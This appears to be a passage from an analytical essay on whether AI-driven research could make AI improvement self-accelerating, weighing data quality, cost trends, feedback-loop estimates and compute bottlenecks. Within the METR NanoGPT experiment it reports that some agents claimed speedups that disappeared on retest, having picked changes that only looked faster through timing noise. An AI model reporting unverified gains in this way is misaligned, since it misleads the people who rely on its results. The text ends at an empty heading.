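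Better text can substitute for more text. Algorithmic progress is usually measured as the improvement that remains after subtracting the effect of compute, so it includes gains from better data. Beren Millidge (2025), in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, argues that better data accounts for a large share. Millidge compares Alibaba's Qwen3 (2025) with Meta's Llama 2 (2023). Their designs and training methods are practically identical, but Qwen3 is far better. Millidge attributes the difference to Qwen3's data, which are more plentiful and include a great deal of material written to teach the skills that benchmarks test.

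Millidge likens this to preparing a child for one exam from birth. The child does very well, but much of the advantage comes from the preparation. AI companies pay doctors and scientists to write questions and worked answers, and they also build copies of popular websites for agents to practise on. Millidge doubts that covering human skills one at a time would suddenly lead to superintelligence. If Millidge is right, some of the measured progress is also the kind of narrow gain the first premise describes.

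Millidge offered experience in the field rather than detailed evidence, and proposed a test that would train old and new model designs on old and new data with the same compute. *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, published on the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's website, reports a small version of this test. Between 2019 and 2025, better data cut the compute needed for a given score by a factor of 12, and better models by a factor of 3.7.

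Those figures are rough. If the two gains were independent, combining them should have cut compute 44-fold, but the measured improvement of 1.57-fold a year comes to only about 15-fold over six years. The test used ten fairly easy benchmarks and tiny models, which benefit most from careful filtering because they have little capacity to spare for useless text. It also probably understated the gains from new designs, many of which are meant to make large training runs possible. MIT FutureTech's *On the Origins of Algorithmic Progress in AI* finds that most of the past decade's efficiency gains in pretraining came from innovations that help more as compute grows.

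Still, the result supports Millidge's basic claim, and it raises the possibility that a shortage of good data could slow recursive self-improvement. Most of the collections in the experiment came from the same archive of web pages, and filtering can improve a fixed archive only up to a point. Repeating the best pages dozens of times works less well than using a larger, less selective collection. The experiment did not test whether text written by AI can make up for that shortage.

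On the other hand, AI may be well suited to improving data. Ryan Greenblatt, whom *Pretraining progress is mostly data* cites, points out that an automated researcher can filter text in many ways, train a model on each version and keep the best. Cunningham and colleagues expect filtering to be a one-time boost, but they think post-training data could be easier to expand because AI can help design new practice environments. For tasks with a reliable outside verifier, such as coding, systems like Absolute Zero already generate their own problems. The data shortage is more serious for work that only people can judge.

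### Scores get cheaper after someone reaches them

Even as costs rise at the frontier, the cost of matching performance that AI has already reached is falling rapidly. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, found that the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five benchmarks in maths, science and games fell about 13-fold a year. The cost of scoring 75 per cent on a set of PhD-level science questions fell from about 30 cents a question at the start of 2025 to 0.04 cents less than 18 months later.

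Roodman's full report, *The plunging price of thought* (2026), puts the price decline at about 47 per cent a quarter since 2023. Estimates vary a lot with the method and the test. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites earlier estimates ranging from about 3-fold to 1,000-fold a year, and Epoch AI's rough figure in February 2026 was 5- to 10-fold.

The cost falls as chips improve, developers train small models to imitate the reasoning of large ones, and models learn to reach an answer with less text. Epoch AI gives an example from FrontierMath, a set of very hard maths problems. In April 2025, a model needed 43 million tokens to score about 27 per cent. By December, a newer one needed about 5 million, and the cost had fallen to roughly a third even though each token was more expensive.

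This weakens Ord's argument about the cost of longer thinking. Suppose a new ability at first takes 100 times the normal compute per answer. It would reach the normal price in under two years if costs fall 13-fold a year, or in about three if they fall fivefold a year.

But a falling price for a benchmark score that models have already reached is not evidence against diminishing returns. Roodman and Bye measure the cost of running models, not of training them, and only at levels that some model has already reached. Each new level could cost more to reach than the last, even as earlier levels get cheaper. Benchmarks may also exaggerate the savings, because small models trained to imitate large ones tend to do especially well on them and be less reliable on other tasks.

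The main benefit for a self-improvement loop is cheaper research labour. If a company spends the same amount on research agents as last year, a 13-fold fall in price lets it run about 13 times as many agents of last year's ability. How much this speeds up progress depends on whether the extra agents produce different ideas and whether there are enough chips to test them.

### What would count as a ceiling

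A training method would have reached a ceiling if its models stopped improving on new, harder tests even as developers kept adding compute and suitable data. A plot of the ECI against the logarithm of compute would then level off. For RL, the equivalent would be a performance limit that larger models, new problems and better training recipes all failed to raise.

Researchers have seen ceilings for particular recipes, such as the 52 per cent that Khatri and colleagues raised to 61, but nobody has shown one for training as a whole. Cunningham and colleagues describe the relation between compute and capability as close to a straight line over many orders of magnitude. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report a record ECI score in November 2026 that was above the earlier trend. That record rules out a general plateau so far, but it doesn't show whether each gain is taking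 more compute, because outsiders don't know how much was used to reach it.

Progress could also slow sharply without a technical ceiling. If money and electricity allowed only 100 times more training compute, the estimated slope would give about 30 more points on the index. At the recent pace of 14 points a year, that is just over two years of progress, and further gains would have to come from better algorithms and data.

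## Diminishing returns in research, and the condition for self-sustaining acceleration

Better algorithms may also become harder to find as research advances. The economists Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb studied this problem in older industries in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020). Cunningham and colleagues cite the paper as evidence that steady progress in fields from agriculture to semiconductors has taken more and more research.

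### The Jones model

Economists often describe this problem with a model that Jones published in 1995:

Ȧ = L^λ × A^(1−β)

A is the level of technology, which here means algorithmic efficiency. Ȧ is the speed at which it improves, and L is the amount of research labour. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), from the research organisation Forethought, explains the two exponents, λ and β. λ is at most 1, because researchers working at the same time partly duplicate each other's work. If λ is 0.5, quadrupling the number of researchers only doubles the speed of progress. β measures how much harder ideas become to find as technology advances.

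Suppose the number of researchers stays fixed and efficiency takes one year to double for the first time. What happens next depends on β:

- If β = 1, the next doublings take two years, four years and eight years. Growth fades, as it does for any β above 0, although efficiency never stops rising.
- If β = 0, every doubling takes one year, and growth is steady.
- If β = −1, the next doublings take six months, three months and so on, and growth accelerates.

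Even when ideas get harder to find, growth can stay steady if research effort keeps increasing. The *return to research* is the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort, and in the Jones model with steady growth it equals λ/β. Tripling efficiency every year requires tripling research effort every year if the return is 1, and increasing it ninefold every year if the return is 0.5.

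### Adding AI to the loop

In the Jones model, research labour comes from outside. Cunningham and colleagues add a loop in which better algorithms make AI more capable, and more capable AI adds to the research effort that produces better algorithms. The loop sustains its own acceleration if

return to research × response of research effort to AI capability × response of capability to algorithmic efficiency > 1

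Each response is an *elasticity*, the percentage change in an output caused by a 1 per cent change in an input. The product of the elasticities is the strength of the loop. If it is 0.6, a 1 per cent gain in efficiency eventually leads to a further 0.6 per cent, then 0.36 per cent, and so on, for a total of 2.5 per cent including the initial gain. If the product is above 1, each round adds more than the last.

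A loop of strength s below 1 multiplies the growth that comes from outside inputs by 1/(1 − s), so it can still speed up progress a great deal. But growth fades if those inputs stop increasing.

### The 15 per cent threshold

Cunningham and colleagues roughly estimated the loop's current strength. They assumed that algorithmic efficiency triples every year and that research effort does too, because both staff and computing power at AI companies have grown about threefold a year. These assumptions give a return to research of 1.

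They used 6.5 for the response of capability to efficiency, which is the number of ECI points gained with each *e*-fold increase in training compute. The loop then passes the threshold if one more ECI point raises research effort by more than 1/6.5, or about 15 per cent. For example, Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would meet the condition if switching to the newer model made its research about 15 per cent more productive.

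To estimate the actual response, they started with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025 together with its coding tool, Claude Code. Studies from around that time did not clearly show that AI made engineers more productive. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher, and Anthropic staff have since reported a fourfold productivity gain in a survey about another model, Claude Mythos Preview. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 per cent per point, compounded.

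That puts the strength of the loop at about 0.56. On these figures, AI feedback would more than double the growth from outside inputs, but it would have to be about 1.8 times as strong to sustain acceleration without them.

The condition also holds computing power fixed. Better AI can also bring in revenue that buys more chips and data, and Cunningham and colleagues show how to add these economic loops to the total. If the research loop has a strength of 0.56, the economic loops would have to contribute another 0.44 to bring the total to 1. The researchers left the economic loops out of the estimate, partly because they expect these loops to work more slowly.

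### How weak the inputs are

In the METR note, Cunningham and Whitfill call the calibration "very loose" and describe it as a first draft. One difficulty is that estimates of algorithmic progress vary widely. For pretraining, Gundlach and colleagues at MIT FutureTech found that efficiency grew 1.5-fold a year in small models and 2.5-fold at the largest scale. In 2024, Ho and colleagues estimated threefold growth a year, the figure that Cunningham and colleagues used. For all training methods together, Whitfill and colleagues estimated 3.5-fold in 2025, and Anson Ho of Epoch AI estimated tenfold in 2026.

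The table shows how the strength of the loop changes with these estimates if the other inputs stay the same.

| Estimate of algorithmic progress | Growth per year | Return to research | Strength of loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining, small models | 1.5-fold | 0.37 | 0.21 |
| Pretraining, largest scale | 2.5-fold | 0.83 | 0.47 |
| Pretraining, 2024 estimate | 3-fold | 1.00 | 0.56 |
| All methods, 2025 estimate | 3.5-fold | 1.14 | 0.64 |
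| All methods, 2026 estimate | 10-fold | 2.10 | 1.18 |

The highest estimate would put the loop above the threshold of 1, but research effort may have grown faster than the assumed threefold a year. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run coding models internally had grown 100-fold in six months. If total research effort grew more than about 3.7-fold a year, even tenfold annual progress would leave the loop below the threshold. Companies do not publish the spending figures that would show how fast research effort grew.

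The value of 6.5 is better measured, but it comes from the effect of more compute, not better algorithms. Using it for both assumes that doubling efficiency improves capability as much as doubling compute does. MIT FutureTech found different rates for small and large models, which casts doubt on that assumption. In an extreme case, better algorithms would stop helping once they had outgrown the available compute.

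Cunningham and colleagues also give a reason to doubt that such a limit is permanent. Researchers may have found methods that suit large training runs because companies kept making their runs larger. If compute stopped growing, people or AI systems could look for methods that make better use of small runs instead.

The weakest input is how much research effort increases with capability. The fourfold gain is the staff's own estimate, and Cunningham and colleagues think it is very likely too high. In METR's survey, technical workers reported only 1.4- to 2-fold gains. Greater productivity on human tasks also does not raise total research effort by the same proportion, because research needs computing power as well as labour.

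### Why Naam's estimate is lower

The futurist and science-fiction writer Ramez Naam is more sceptical. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026), he estimates that the loop would have to be roughly 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. That puts its current strength at 0.1 to 0.2, compared with 0.56 in the calibration by Cunningham and colleagues.

Naam credits their model in the chart of the loop's strength, so the difference probably comes from the inputs. The figure of 0.56 assumes that the fourfold productivity gain is accurate and that it applies to all research effort. Correcting these two assumptions is enough to produce Naam's range.

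Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that researchers' salaries made up about a third of the cost of developing models. If labour also contributes a third of research effort, making researchers four times as productive raises total effort only about 1.6-fold (the cube root of four). The strength of the loop then falls to 0.19, and the loop would have to be about 5 times stronger for the acceleration to sustain itself. If the true productivity gain is twofold, it would have to be about 11 times stronger.

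The two estimates therefore conflict less than they seem to. Cunningham and colleagues used a generous figure to show that the loop falls short even then, while Naam's estimate is closer to what more cautious inputs would give. Neither estimate implies that AI progress is about to stop. With a strength of 0.1 to 0.2, the loop would still add 11 to 25 per cent to the growth from outside inputs, and Naam expects AI to keep improving faster than almost any other technology.

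### Why the loop may be getting stronger

An average over 16 points can hide a recent increase. Cunningham and colleagues note that the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 raised research productivity far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2. If the whole fourfold gain had come in the last eight points, the response over that range would have been about 17 per cent per point, just above the threshold.

They also suggest estimating the response from spending, by multiplying the share of research spending that goes on running AI by the value of one ECI point to that AI labour. Older studies imply that a one-point improvement is worth about as much as running 16 to 35 per cent more AI researchers. On those figures, with a return to research of 1, the loop would pass the threshold only if running AI took up somewhere between half and all of research spending.

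No company publishes that share, but OpenAI's 100-fold increase suggests that it is rising quickly from a low level. Salvaggio reports that METR estimates Anthropic's benchmark scores recently improved at twice their earlier rate, mostly because of AI assistance. This is another sign of a stronger loop. But the growing share cannot keep strengthening the loop indefinitely, because the share cannot exceed 100 per cent.

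### If AI did all the research

A feedback loop that is too weak to sustain acceleration while people do much of the research might become strong enough once AI does all of it. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson examined that case in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), also from Forethought. They asked whether better software alone could sustain an acceleration if the amount of computer hardware stayed fixed.

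Full automation simplifies the condition. If efficiency doubles, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers. Forethought's 2026 paper therefore sets research labour equal to K × A, where K is the computing power that runs the researchers. The Jones model becomes

Ȧ = K^λ × A^(1+λ−β)

Growth accelerates if the exponent of A is above 1. This requires λ to be larger than β, or equivalently, the return to research to be above 1. The condition doesn't require an estimate of how much each ECI point helps human researchers, because AI has replaced them in this scenario.

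Eth and Davidson conclude that the return is probably above 1. They found that software efficiency has likely been growing faster than research effort, measured by the number of researchers. The training efficiency of language models had doubled about every eight months from 2012 to 2023. The cost of running models of a given ability had halved about every 3.6 months since late 2021, partly because of cheaper hardware and lower profit margins. They settled on a doubling time of about six months for both training and running efficiency.

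Small changes in these figures can reverse the conclusion. If research effort triples every year, as Cunningham and colleagues assume, a six-month doubling time gives a return of 1.26 and growth accelerates, while the eight-month figure gives 0.95 and growth fades. The 95 per cent confidence interval for training efficiency runs from 5 to 14 months, so the return could be anywhere from 0.54 to 1.51.

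The efficiency figures may understate progress. They mostly leave out improvements that let AI do something new, which Eth and Davidson think may matter more than doing old tasks with less compute. The eight-month figure also excludes gains from better post-training and prompting.

The wider history of software is less encouraging. Eth and Davidson cite a study of many types of algorithm over several decades. For very large problems, close to half of them hardly improved. About a quarter doubled in efficiency every one to three years, and another quarter doubled more than once a year. Fast progress in language models so far does not guarantee that the next method will improve as quickly.

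Even with a return below 1, full automation could begin with a burst of very fast progress. Eth and Davidson expect that a company could soon run orders of magnitude more AI researchers than there are leading human researchers today. Progress would then slow from a much faster start, and AI might improve a great deal before the slowdown became noticeable. They acknowledge that limited compute for experiments and the length of training runs would slow the process, but think more efficient algorithms could partly make up for both.

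The time each round of self-improvement takes also limits how explosive the growth can be. In the Jones model with constant exponents, any exponent of A above 1 leads to infinite efficiency in a finite time. Forethought's 2026 paper shows that this cannot happen if each generation takes a fixed time to build. If every new model took three months, only four generations would fit into a year, and capability would remain finite however large each improvement was. Progress could still accelerate, so a fixed build time would limit an intelligence explosion but would not by itself cause a stall.

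### The apple-picking model

These models represent the state of research with a single number, which leaves out the difference between easy and hard ideas. Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, compare a research problem to an apple tree. People can reach every apple, while an AI agent picks quickly but can reach only the lower branches. The share of improvements that nobody has found yet is

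s × e^(−h−a) + (1 − s) × e^(−h)

where s is the share within the agent's reach, and h and a are the amounts of human and agent searching.

Suppose the agent can find 40 per cent of the improvements and, for the same money, searches five times as fast as a person. The table shows the percentage of improvements left to find if the agent or the person works alone.

| Units of money spent | Agent alone | Human alone |
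|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75 | 82 |
| 2 | 65 | 67 |
| 3 | 62 | 55 |
| 4 | 61 | 45 |

The agent starts faster, but it can never get below 60 per cent. Each unit of spending on the human removes the same fraction of what remains. A company should therefore use the agent first and switch to people once the agent's returns fall to the same level as theirs. Running the agent twice gives less than twice the benefit, which is consistent with Lambert's view that similar agents soon run out of different ideas.

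In this model, each new generation of AI produces a jump in progress, after which research returns to its human pace. Frequent releases could make these jumps look smooth. In the other models described above, better AI speeds up research for as long as people use it.

The jumps can still become self-sustaining if enough undiscovered improvements lie just beyond the current agents' reach. Making those improvements would produce an agent that could find still more. Cunningham and Shetty express the condition in terms of METR's time horizon. Progress becomes explosive if each doubling of the agents' time horizon leads them to more than double the next generation's.

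Some evidence for the model comes from the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed loss as quickly as possible. Starting in May 2024, contestants cut the time from 45 minutes to 1.4 minutes over 77 successive records. Muon, a training method that a person invented during the contest, cut the time by 21 per cent in one step, and developers have since used it to train much larger models. Two improvements made with AI used standard programming techniques and cut the time by about 1.2 and 0.9 per cent.

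Other AI contributions have been larger. In 2025, Google's AlphaEvolve agent made an important piece of the training code for Gemini, Google's main model, 23 per cent faster. Cunningham and Shetty estimated that, as of March 2026, agents could advance already well-optimised code by the equivalent of a week to a month of professional work before their returns fell sharply.

The apple-picking model simplifies research in ways that may make agents look less useful than they are. It assumes that finding one improvement does not reveal others, but a human discovery often gives agents new things to try. It also leaves out people and agents working together.

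### How far money goes on the NanoGPT speedrun

*Expenditure horizon* (METR, 2026) measured how quickly agents' returns fall. An agent's *expenditure horizon* is the budget at which it achieves the same improvement as people would for the same money, and beyond which people become the better investment.

To estimate the cost of human work, METR interviewed two prolific contributors to the NanoGPT speedrun. Their answers implied that making training 1 per cent faster took about 16 hours, or $2,400 at $150 an hour. Using a language model to estimate the effort behind past contributions produced a similar figure. METR rounded the cost to $2,500.

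The researchers then ran six long attempts with AI agents, starting from a record of 85.56 seconds set in March 2026. The agents could test their ideas on powerful chips at any time, and experiments made up about 70 to 90 per cent of the cost of most runs. After more than $10,000 of spending, the estimated horizons ranged from zero to $3,000. At the human rate, spending $3,000 yields an improvement of about 1.2 per cent.

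The agents running on GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 reported better times, but their final programs were no faster than the starting point when METR retested them. The agents had selected changes that appeared faster because of random variation in the timing. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 made real improvements, although the contest's maintainer would have accepted only about 70 per cent of their changes.

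Cunningham and colleagues see this as evidence that running more agents currently adds little to algorithmic progress. But the test has important limits. It covered only one small problem, and the cost of the human work is very uncertain. The agents also worked alone, and some people may get much more from an agent they direct. METR thinks a better set-up would have lowered the agents' costs, though it doubts this would have changed the horizons much.

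The results for humans are more hopeful. METR found that the effort people needed for each percentage point had stayed roughly constant since January 2025, although the researchers had expected it to rise. Constant effort corresponds to β = 0 in the Jones model, so ideas for this problem did not become noticeably harder to find. The finding relies on two interviews and a language model's guesses, and contestants could borrow ideas from other projects. Still, it is a counterexample to the assumption that every further gain must take more effort.

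The difference between older and newer models also matters more for self-improvement than the low horizon of any one model. If each generation can make many improvements that the previous one could not, rapidly falling returns within a generation need not slow overall progress. According to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*, METR did not test Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol or Claude Opus 5, which came out after the models it studied. Anthropic reports that Opus 5 wastes less effort on dead ends and checks its work more reliably, both of which should extend its expenditure horizon.

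## What happens when AI speeds up only part of the work

AI research needs ideas, code, and the chips and time to test them. Inputs are *complementary* if more of one helps little without more of the others, as with bricks and mortar. They are *substitutes* if more of one can make up for less of another. When AI makes one of several complementary inputs abundant, the scarce ones limit how fast research moves. Self-improvement can then slow down even while AI keeps getting better at its part of the work.

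### Amdahl's law

Amdahl's law, which Lambert invokes, describes the simplest case. Duraisamy (2025), in *AI, Bottlenecks and Reality*, applies it to science. If AI does a share f of the work S times as fast, and the rest takes as long as before, the whole job speeds up by a factor of

1 ÷ (1 − f + f/S)

Suppose a project takes 100 days and AI can take over 80 days' worth of it. Even if AI does that part instantly, people still need 20 days for the rest, so the project runs at most five times as fast. Even an AI that does its part only ten times as fast would cut the total to 28 days. Taking over another ten days of the human work would help more than further speed, because it would raise the limit from five times to ten.

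Google's AlphaEvolve agent sped up one piece of Gemini's training code by 23 per cent, but this cut total training time by only 1 per cent, according to *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025). Amdahl's law implies that this piece took up about 5 per cent of the training time, so even making it instant would have saved only about 5 per cent.

The law implies modest gains for a long time and large ones near the end. The maximum speedup is 2 times when AI can do half the work, 5 times at 80 per cent and 100 times at 99 per cent. If AI took over half of the remaining human work every year, this maximum would double every year. How fast AI takes over the last tasks therefore matters more than how fast it takes over the first ones. Jones and Tonetti modelled a US economy in which AI gradually automates the production of both goods and ideas. Growth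 accelerated in their model, but the acceleration was "remarkably slow", because weak links in the chain of tasks held back the whole economy.

Amdahl's law also assumes that the mix of tasks stays the same, but researchers can do more of the tasks that AI speeds up. Thomas Kwa (2026), of METR, used this idea to estimate how much coding agents help at Anthropic, where contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa assumes that researchers used to spend half their time coding. If research needed code and other work in fixed proportions, instant coding would free researchers to do twice as much other work, so they could use only twice as much code. The eightfold increase suggests that the proportions are flexible.

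Kwa uses a standard formula for flexible proportions to estimate that each researcher's output rises by a factor of √8, or about 2.8. That may be too high, because AI tends to write longer code and people now write programs they wouldn't have bothered with before. Correcting for length, and assuming that AI speeds up important code less than routine code, lowers the estimate to about 2. Others at METR disagree with Kwa's assumptions.

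### Many agents at once

The same law limits research agents working in parallel. If agents can divide up 95 per cent of a project, 20 of them finish it about 10 times as fast as one, and a thousand finish it less than 20 times as fast.

AI companies may soon have far more agents than that. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) estimate that OpenAI's chips can generate about 10 trillion tokens a day. On one set of AI research tasks, models used about 500,000 tokens to do up to a day's work. The chips could therefore do the work of about 20 million researchers, give or take a factor of ten, if expert-level AI cost no more to run than current models.

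In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, Trammell (2026) argues that the usual growth models overstate what an automated research workforce could achieve. In those models, each extra researcher adds less than the last, but enough researchers can still make progress arbitrarily fast. In reality, no number of engineers could double a factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they have to find, build and test one round of improvements before starting the next. Some calculations in AI experiments must also wait for earlier ones, and more chips let a company run more experiments at once without making each one shorter.

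Agents also have to avoid duplicating each other's work, learn from each other's results and combine what they find. Trammell calls the tools for doing this *parallelisation technology*, and gives Anthropic's teams of agents as an example. If these tools improve as fast as the number of agents grows, the usual models hold. If they improve more slowly, but still faster than technology in general, progress still becomes explosive, but later. If they improve only fast enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth, automation may raise the rate of progress without making it accelerate indefinitely.

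Nobody knows which of these cases applies to AI research. Trammell still thinks automated research would probably lead to an explosion, partly because agents can share code and experimental records without years of training. Trammell shares Lambert's concern that copies of one model think alike, but expects companies to train more varied agents eventually. One way to measure the limit would be to give increasingly large groups of agents the same problem, such as the NanoGPT speedrun, and the same amount of time.

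### Experimental compute

Even well-coordinated agents need chips to test their ideas. In Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Ryan Greenblatt estimates that the speed of algorithmic progress is roughly proportional to

labour^0.55 × compute^0.45

Here, labour means how fast the staff effectively work, and compute means the computing power used for experiments. Ten times the labour with the same compute gives about 3.5 times the progress. Greenblatt is unsure of the exponents and finds values from 0.3 to 0.7 for labour somewhat plausible, which would mean a gain of 2 to 5 times.

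In this model, extra labour always helps, but acceleration on a fixed stock of chips becomes harder. Under a condition that Whitfill and Wu derive, the return to research would have to exceed 1/0.55, or about 1.8, instead of 1, so the return of 1.26 implied by a six-month doubling time for efficiency would no longer be enough.

Other models have a hard ceiling. One common formula, with labour and compute both starting at 1, is

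speed = (½ × labour^ρ + ½ × compute^ρ)^(1/ρ)

where ρ is a negative number. As labour grows without limit, its term shrinks to zero and the speed approaches 2^(−1/ρ). Tom Davidson calculates this ceiling in *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* With ρ = −0.4, a value that Epoch AI had used, software progress could never be more than about six times as fast as it is today. Economists' estimates of ρ range from −1.2 to −0.15, which puts the ceiling anywhere from about 2 to 100 times today's speed.

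The table compares the formulas with compute held fixed. When ρ = −1, the ceiling formula is the same as Amdahl's law for a job where AI does half the work.

| Labour | Ceiling, ρ = −1 | Ceiling, ρ = −0.4 | Labour^0.55 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 1.8 | 2.4 | 3.5 |
| 100 times | 2.0 | 3.9 | 13 |
| 1,000 times | 2.0 | 4.9 | 45 |
| Unlimited | 2.0 | 5.7 | No limit |

With ten times the labour, the results are close enough for measurement error to hide much of the difference, but with a thousand times the labour they differ more than twentyfold. Experience with a moderate speed-up is therefore a poor guide to what millions of agents could do, and Greenblatt trusts the 0.55 formula only for changes of less than about thirtyfold. Even with a ceiling of six, progress could be much faster than today's for a while before diminishing returns slowed it.

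At the extreme, *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) treats experimental compute as the only input to research. In that model, halving the growth rate of compute also halves the growth rate of the time horizon, however many agents are available.

### Two opposite answers from the same companies

Whitfill and Wu studied how OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek combined staff and compute between 2014 and 2024. They estimated the *elasticity of substitution*, the percentage by which a company raises its ratio of compute to staff when compute becomes 1 per cent cheaper relative to wages. Compute and staff are substitutes if this value is above 1 and complements if it is below 1.

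When Whitfill and Wu measured compute as raw computing power, the elasticity was 2.58. Researchers could apparently make up for a shortage of chips, for example by designing experiments more carefully. But an AI company may need to test ideas on models close in size to its largest one. When Whitfill and Wu measured compute as the number of such experiments a company could run, the elasticity was −0.10. A negative value is impossible in their model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero, the value for perfect complements.

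The results differ because computing power became much cheaper, but the largest models grew faster than its price fell. A near-full-size experiment therefore became more expensive, and its price rose faster than wages. Companies still spent a growing share of their money on compute. They were switching to the cheaper input if they were buying computing power, but paying more for something that staff could not replace if they were buying large experiments.

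If compute and labour are substitutes, software progress can accelerate despite a shortage of chips. If they are complements, it can accelerate on fixed hardware only if ideas get easier to find as technology advances. But if ideas did get easier to find, a fixed number of human researchers would already produce accelerating progress, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible.

The data are too weak to settle the question. There are only 27 observations, and the staff numbers include people who do no research. Whitfill and Wu had no record of research compute over time, so they assumed that each company used a third as much compute for research as for training every year. That assumption keeps the number of near-full-size experiments constant, and they warn that the estimate based on those experiments could be badly wrong. A different ratio would not matter if it had stayed constant,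 but nobody outside the companies knows whether it did.

In their earlier report for Forethought, Eth and Davidson argue that more efficient algorithms could ease the compute bottleneck by letting a company run more experiments on the same chips. That works only if the experiments don't have to grow along with the models. If algorithms become twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many experiments of the old size, but they can also train a model with twice the effective compute. If researchers must test ideas near that new scale, each experiment also needs twice the effective compute, and the number they can run stays the same.

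Learning from small experiments could break this link. If a test at a thousandth of full size were good enough, a company could run a thousand times as many tests. Whitfill and Wu note that a fixed advantage like this does not change the condition for an explosion, so methods for predicting large results from small ones would have to keep improving. Chan and colleagues think more research could plausibly improve these methods, and consider the evidence on compute mixed.

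### Gains that depend on scale

Small experiments are most informative when an improvement works equally well at every scale. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tested whether past improvements did, using the best-known estimate of progress, a 22,000-fold gain in pretraining efficiency between 2012 and 2023.

They took a small modern Transformer, replaced individual components with older versions, and measured how much more compute the model then needed. Most changes made less than a twofold difference. The improvements also overlapped. Multiplied together, the individual gains, including the gain from replacing the older LSTM design with the Transformer, came to 21.7-fold, but the measured total was 7.9-fold. Even after adding published estimates for other innovations, the team could explain less than a 100-fold gain at small scale.

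They propose that the rest comes from a few changes that help more as compute grows. In their experiments, an LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as a Transformer to reach a modest level of performance and 29 times as much to reach a higher one. They extrapolate that the Transformer's advantage was about 77-fold at 2017 compute levels. Switching to Chinchilla's balance between model size and training text also helped more at large scale. By 2023, these two changes together account for a gain of about 1,300-fold, out of the 3,360-fold that the team could reconstruct. The 2023 figures rely on a very long extrapolation, because the largest Transformers in the experiments had only 29 million parameters.

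Some measured algorithmic progress may therefore have come from buying chips. A company that kept training the same Transformer with more compute would have seen its efficiency advantage over LSTMs rise every year, even if nobody invented anything new. A self-improvement loop running on fixed hardware would not get that part of the gain, so forecasts based on past efficiency growth could be too high.

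### Growth spurts

AI may also be good at improving some parts of a model's training and poor at improving others. Cunningham and colleagues show how this can produce a burst of progress that then fades. Suppose training requires two processes whose compute costs add up. If A₁ and A₂ are the efficiencies of the two processes, overall efficiency A is given by

1/A = 1/A₁ + 1/A₂

If both processes start with an efficiency of 2, overall efficiency is 1. If AI then improves only A₂, a tenfold gain raises overall efficiency to 1.82. Even an infinite gain would raise it only to 2, because the other process is no more efficient than before.

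The feedback weakens as A₂ improves. At the start, a 1 per cent improvement in A₂ raises overall efficiency by 0.5 per cent. After the tenfold gain, the same improvement raises overall efficiency by only 0.09 per cent. A loop could therefore start above the threshold for self-sustaining acceleration and later fall below it, even though the AI had become no worse at its task. Progress would pick up again if AI learned to improve the other process too.

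The size of the burst depends on how much of the work AI can speed up. If the process it speeds up accounts for 90 per cent of the initial cost instead of half, overall efficiency can rise tenfold. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most where checking a result takes few resources, such as making finished models run faster, and least where checking takes many, such as designing new network architectures. An early acceleration in AI research would so be weak evidence that the acceleration will last, unless AI is also improving the parts that take many resources to test.

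### When narrow progress leaves broad abilities behind

A similar imbalance can arise between narrow capabilities, which help to optimise AI, and broad ones, which matter in the wider economy. In the model by Cunningham and colleagues, better algorithms raise both, but only narrow capability feeds back into AI research. The self-improvement loop can therefore speed up without broad capability improving any faster.

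Whether broad capability keeps up with algorithmic efficiency depends on how much of each efficiency gain carries over to it. Suppose that each time efficiency doubles, its growth rate rises by 20 per cent, but the effect of a given gain on broad capability falls by 30 per cent. Each doubling then multiplies the growth rate of broad capability by 1.2 × 0.7 = 0.84. After five doublings, efficiency is growing about 2.5 times as fast as at the start, while broad capability is growing at less than half its initial rate.

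The economists capture this with a term they call the *superelasticity*. The ordinary elasticity is the percentage gain in broad capability from a 1 per cent gain in efficiency. The superelasticity is the percentage change in that elasticity for each 1 per cent gain in efficiency. It is zero if the elasticity stays constant, and about −0.5 in the example. When it is negative, broad capability accelerates only if efficiency growth speeds up enough to outweigh it.

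A shortage of data could make it negative. Coding agents can generate their own training material, but Chan and colleagues point out that progress in fields such as biology may depend more on slow, noisy or expensive feedback from the real world. More efficient training would then be of limited use, because the missing data would still have to be collected.

Cunningham and colleagues guess that the superelasticity is close to zero for capability as measured by the Epoch Capabilities Index, since scores have risen steadily with the logarithm of compute. This is only limited reassurance about broad capability, because benchmark gains don't always carry over to real work.

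A long lag in broad abilities could end abruptly if advances in a narrow system spilled over into other fields. If the system found a way to learn from very few examples, or to keep learning while in use, a lack of data would matter much less in those fields. In the example, if a discovery restored the original carry-over after five doublings, broad capability would go from growing less than half as fast as at the start to growing 2.5 times as fast.

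The lag could also slow the narrow loop. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that agents might keep finding small algorithmic improvements but lack the taste and vision needed for major breakthroughs. AI research itself would then depend on abilities that the loop wasn't improving.

### Revenue that buys more compute

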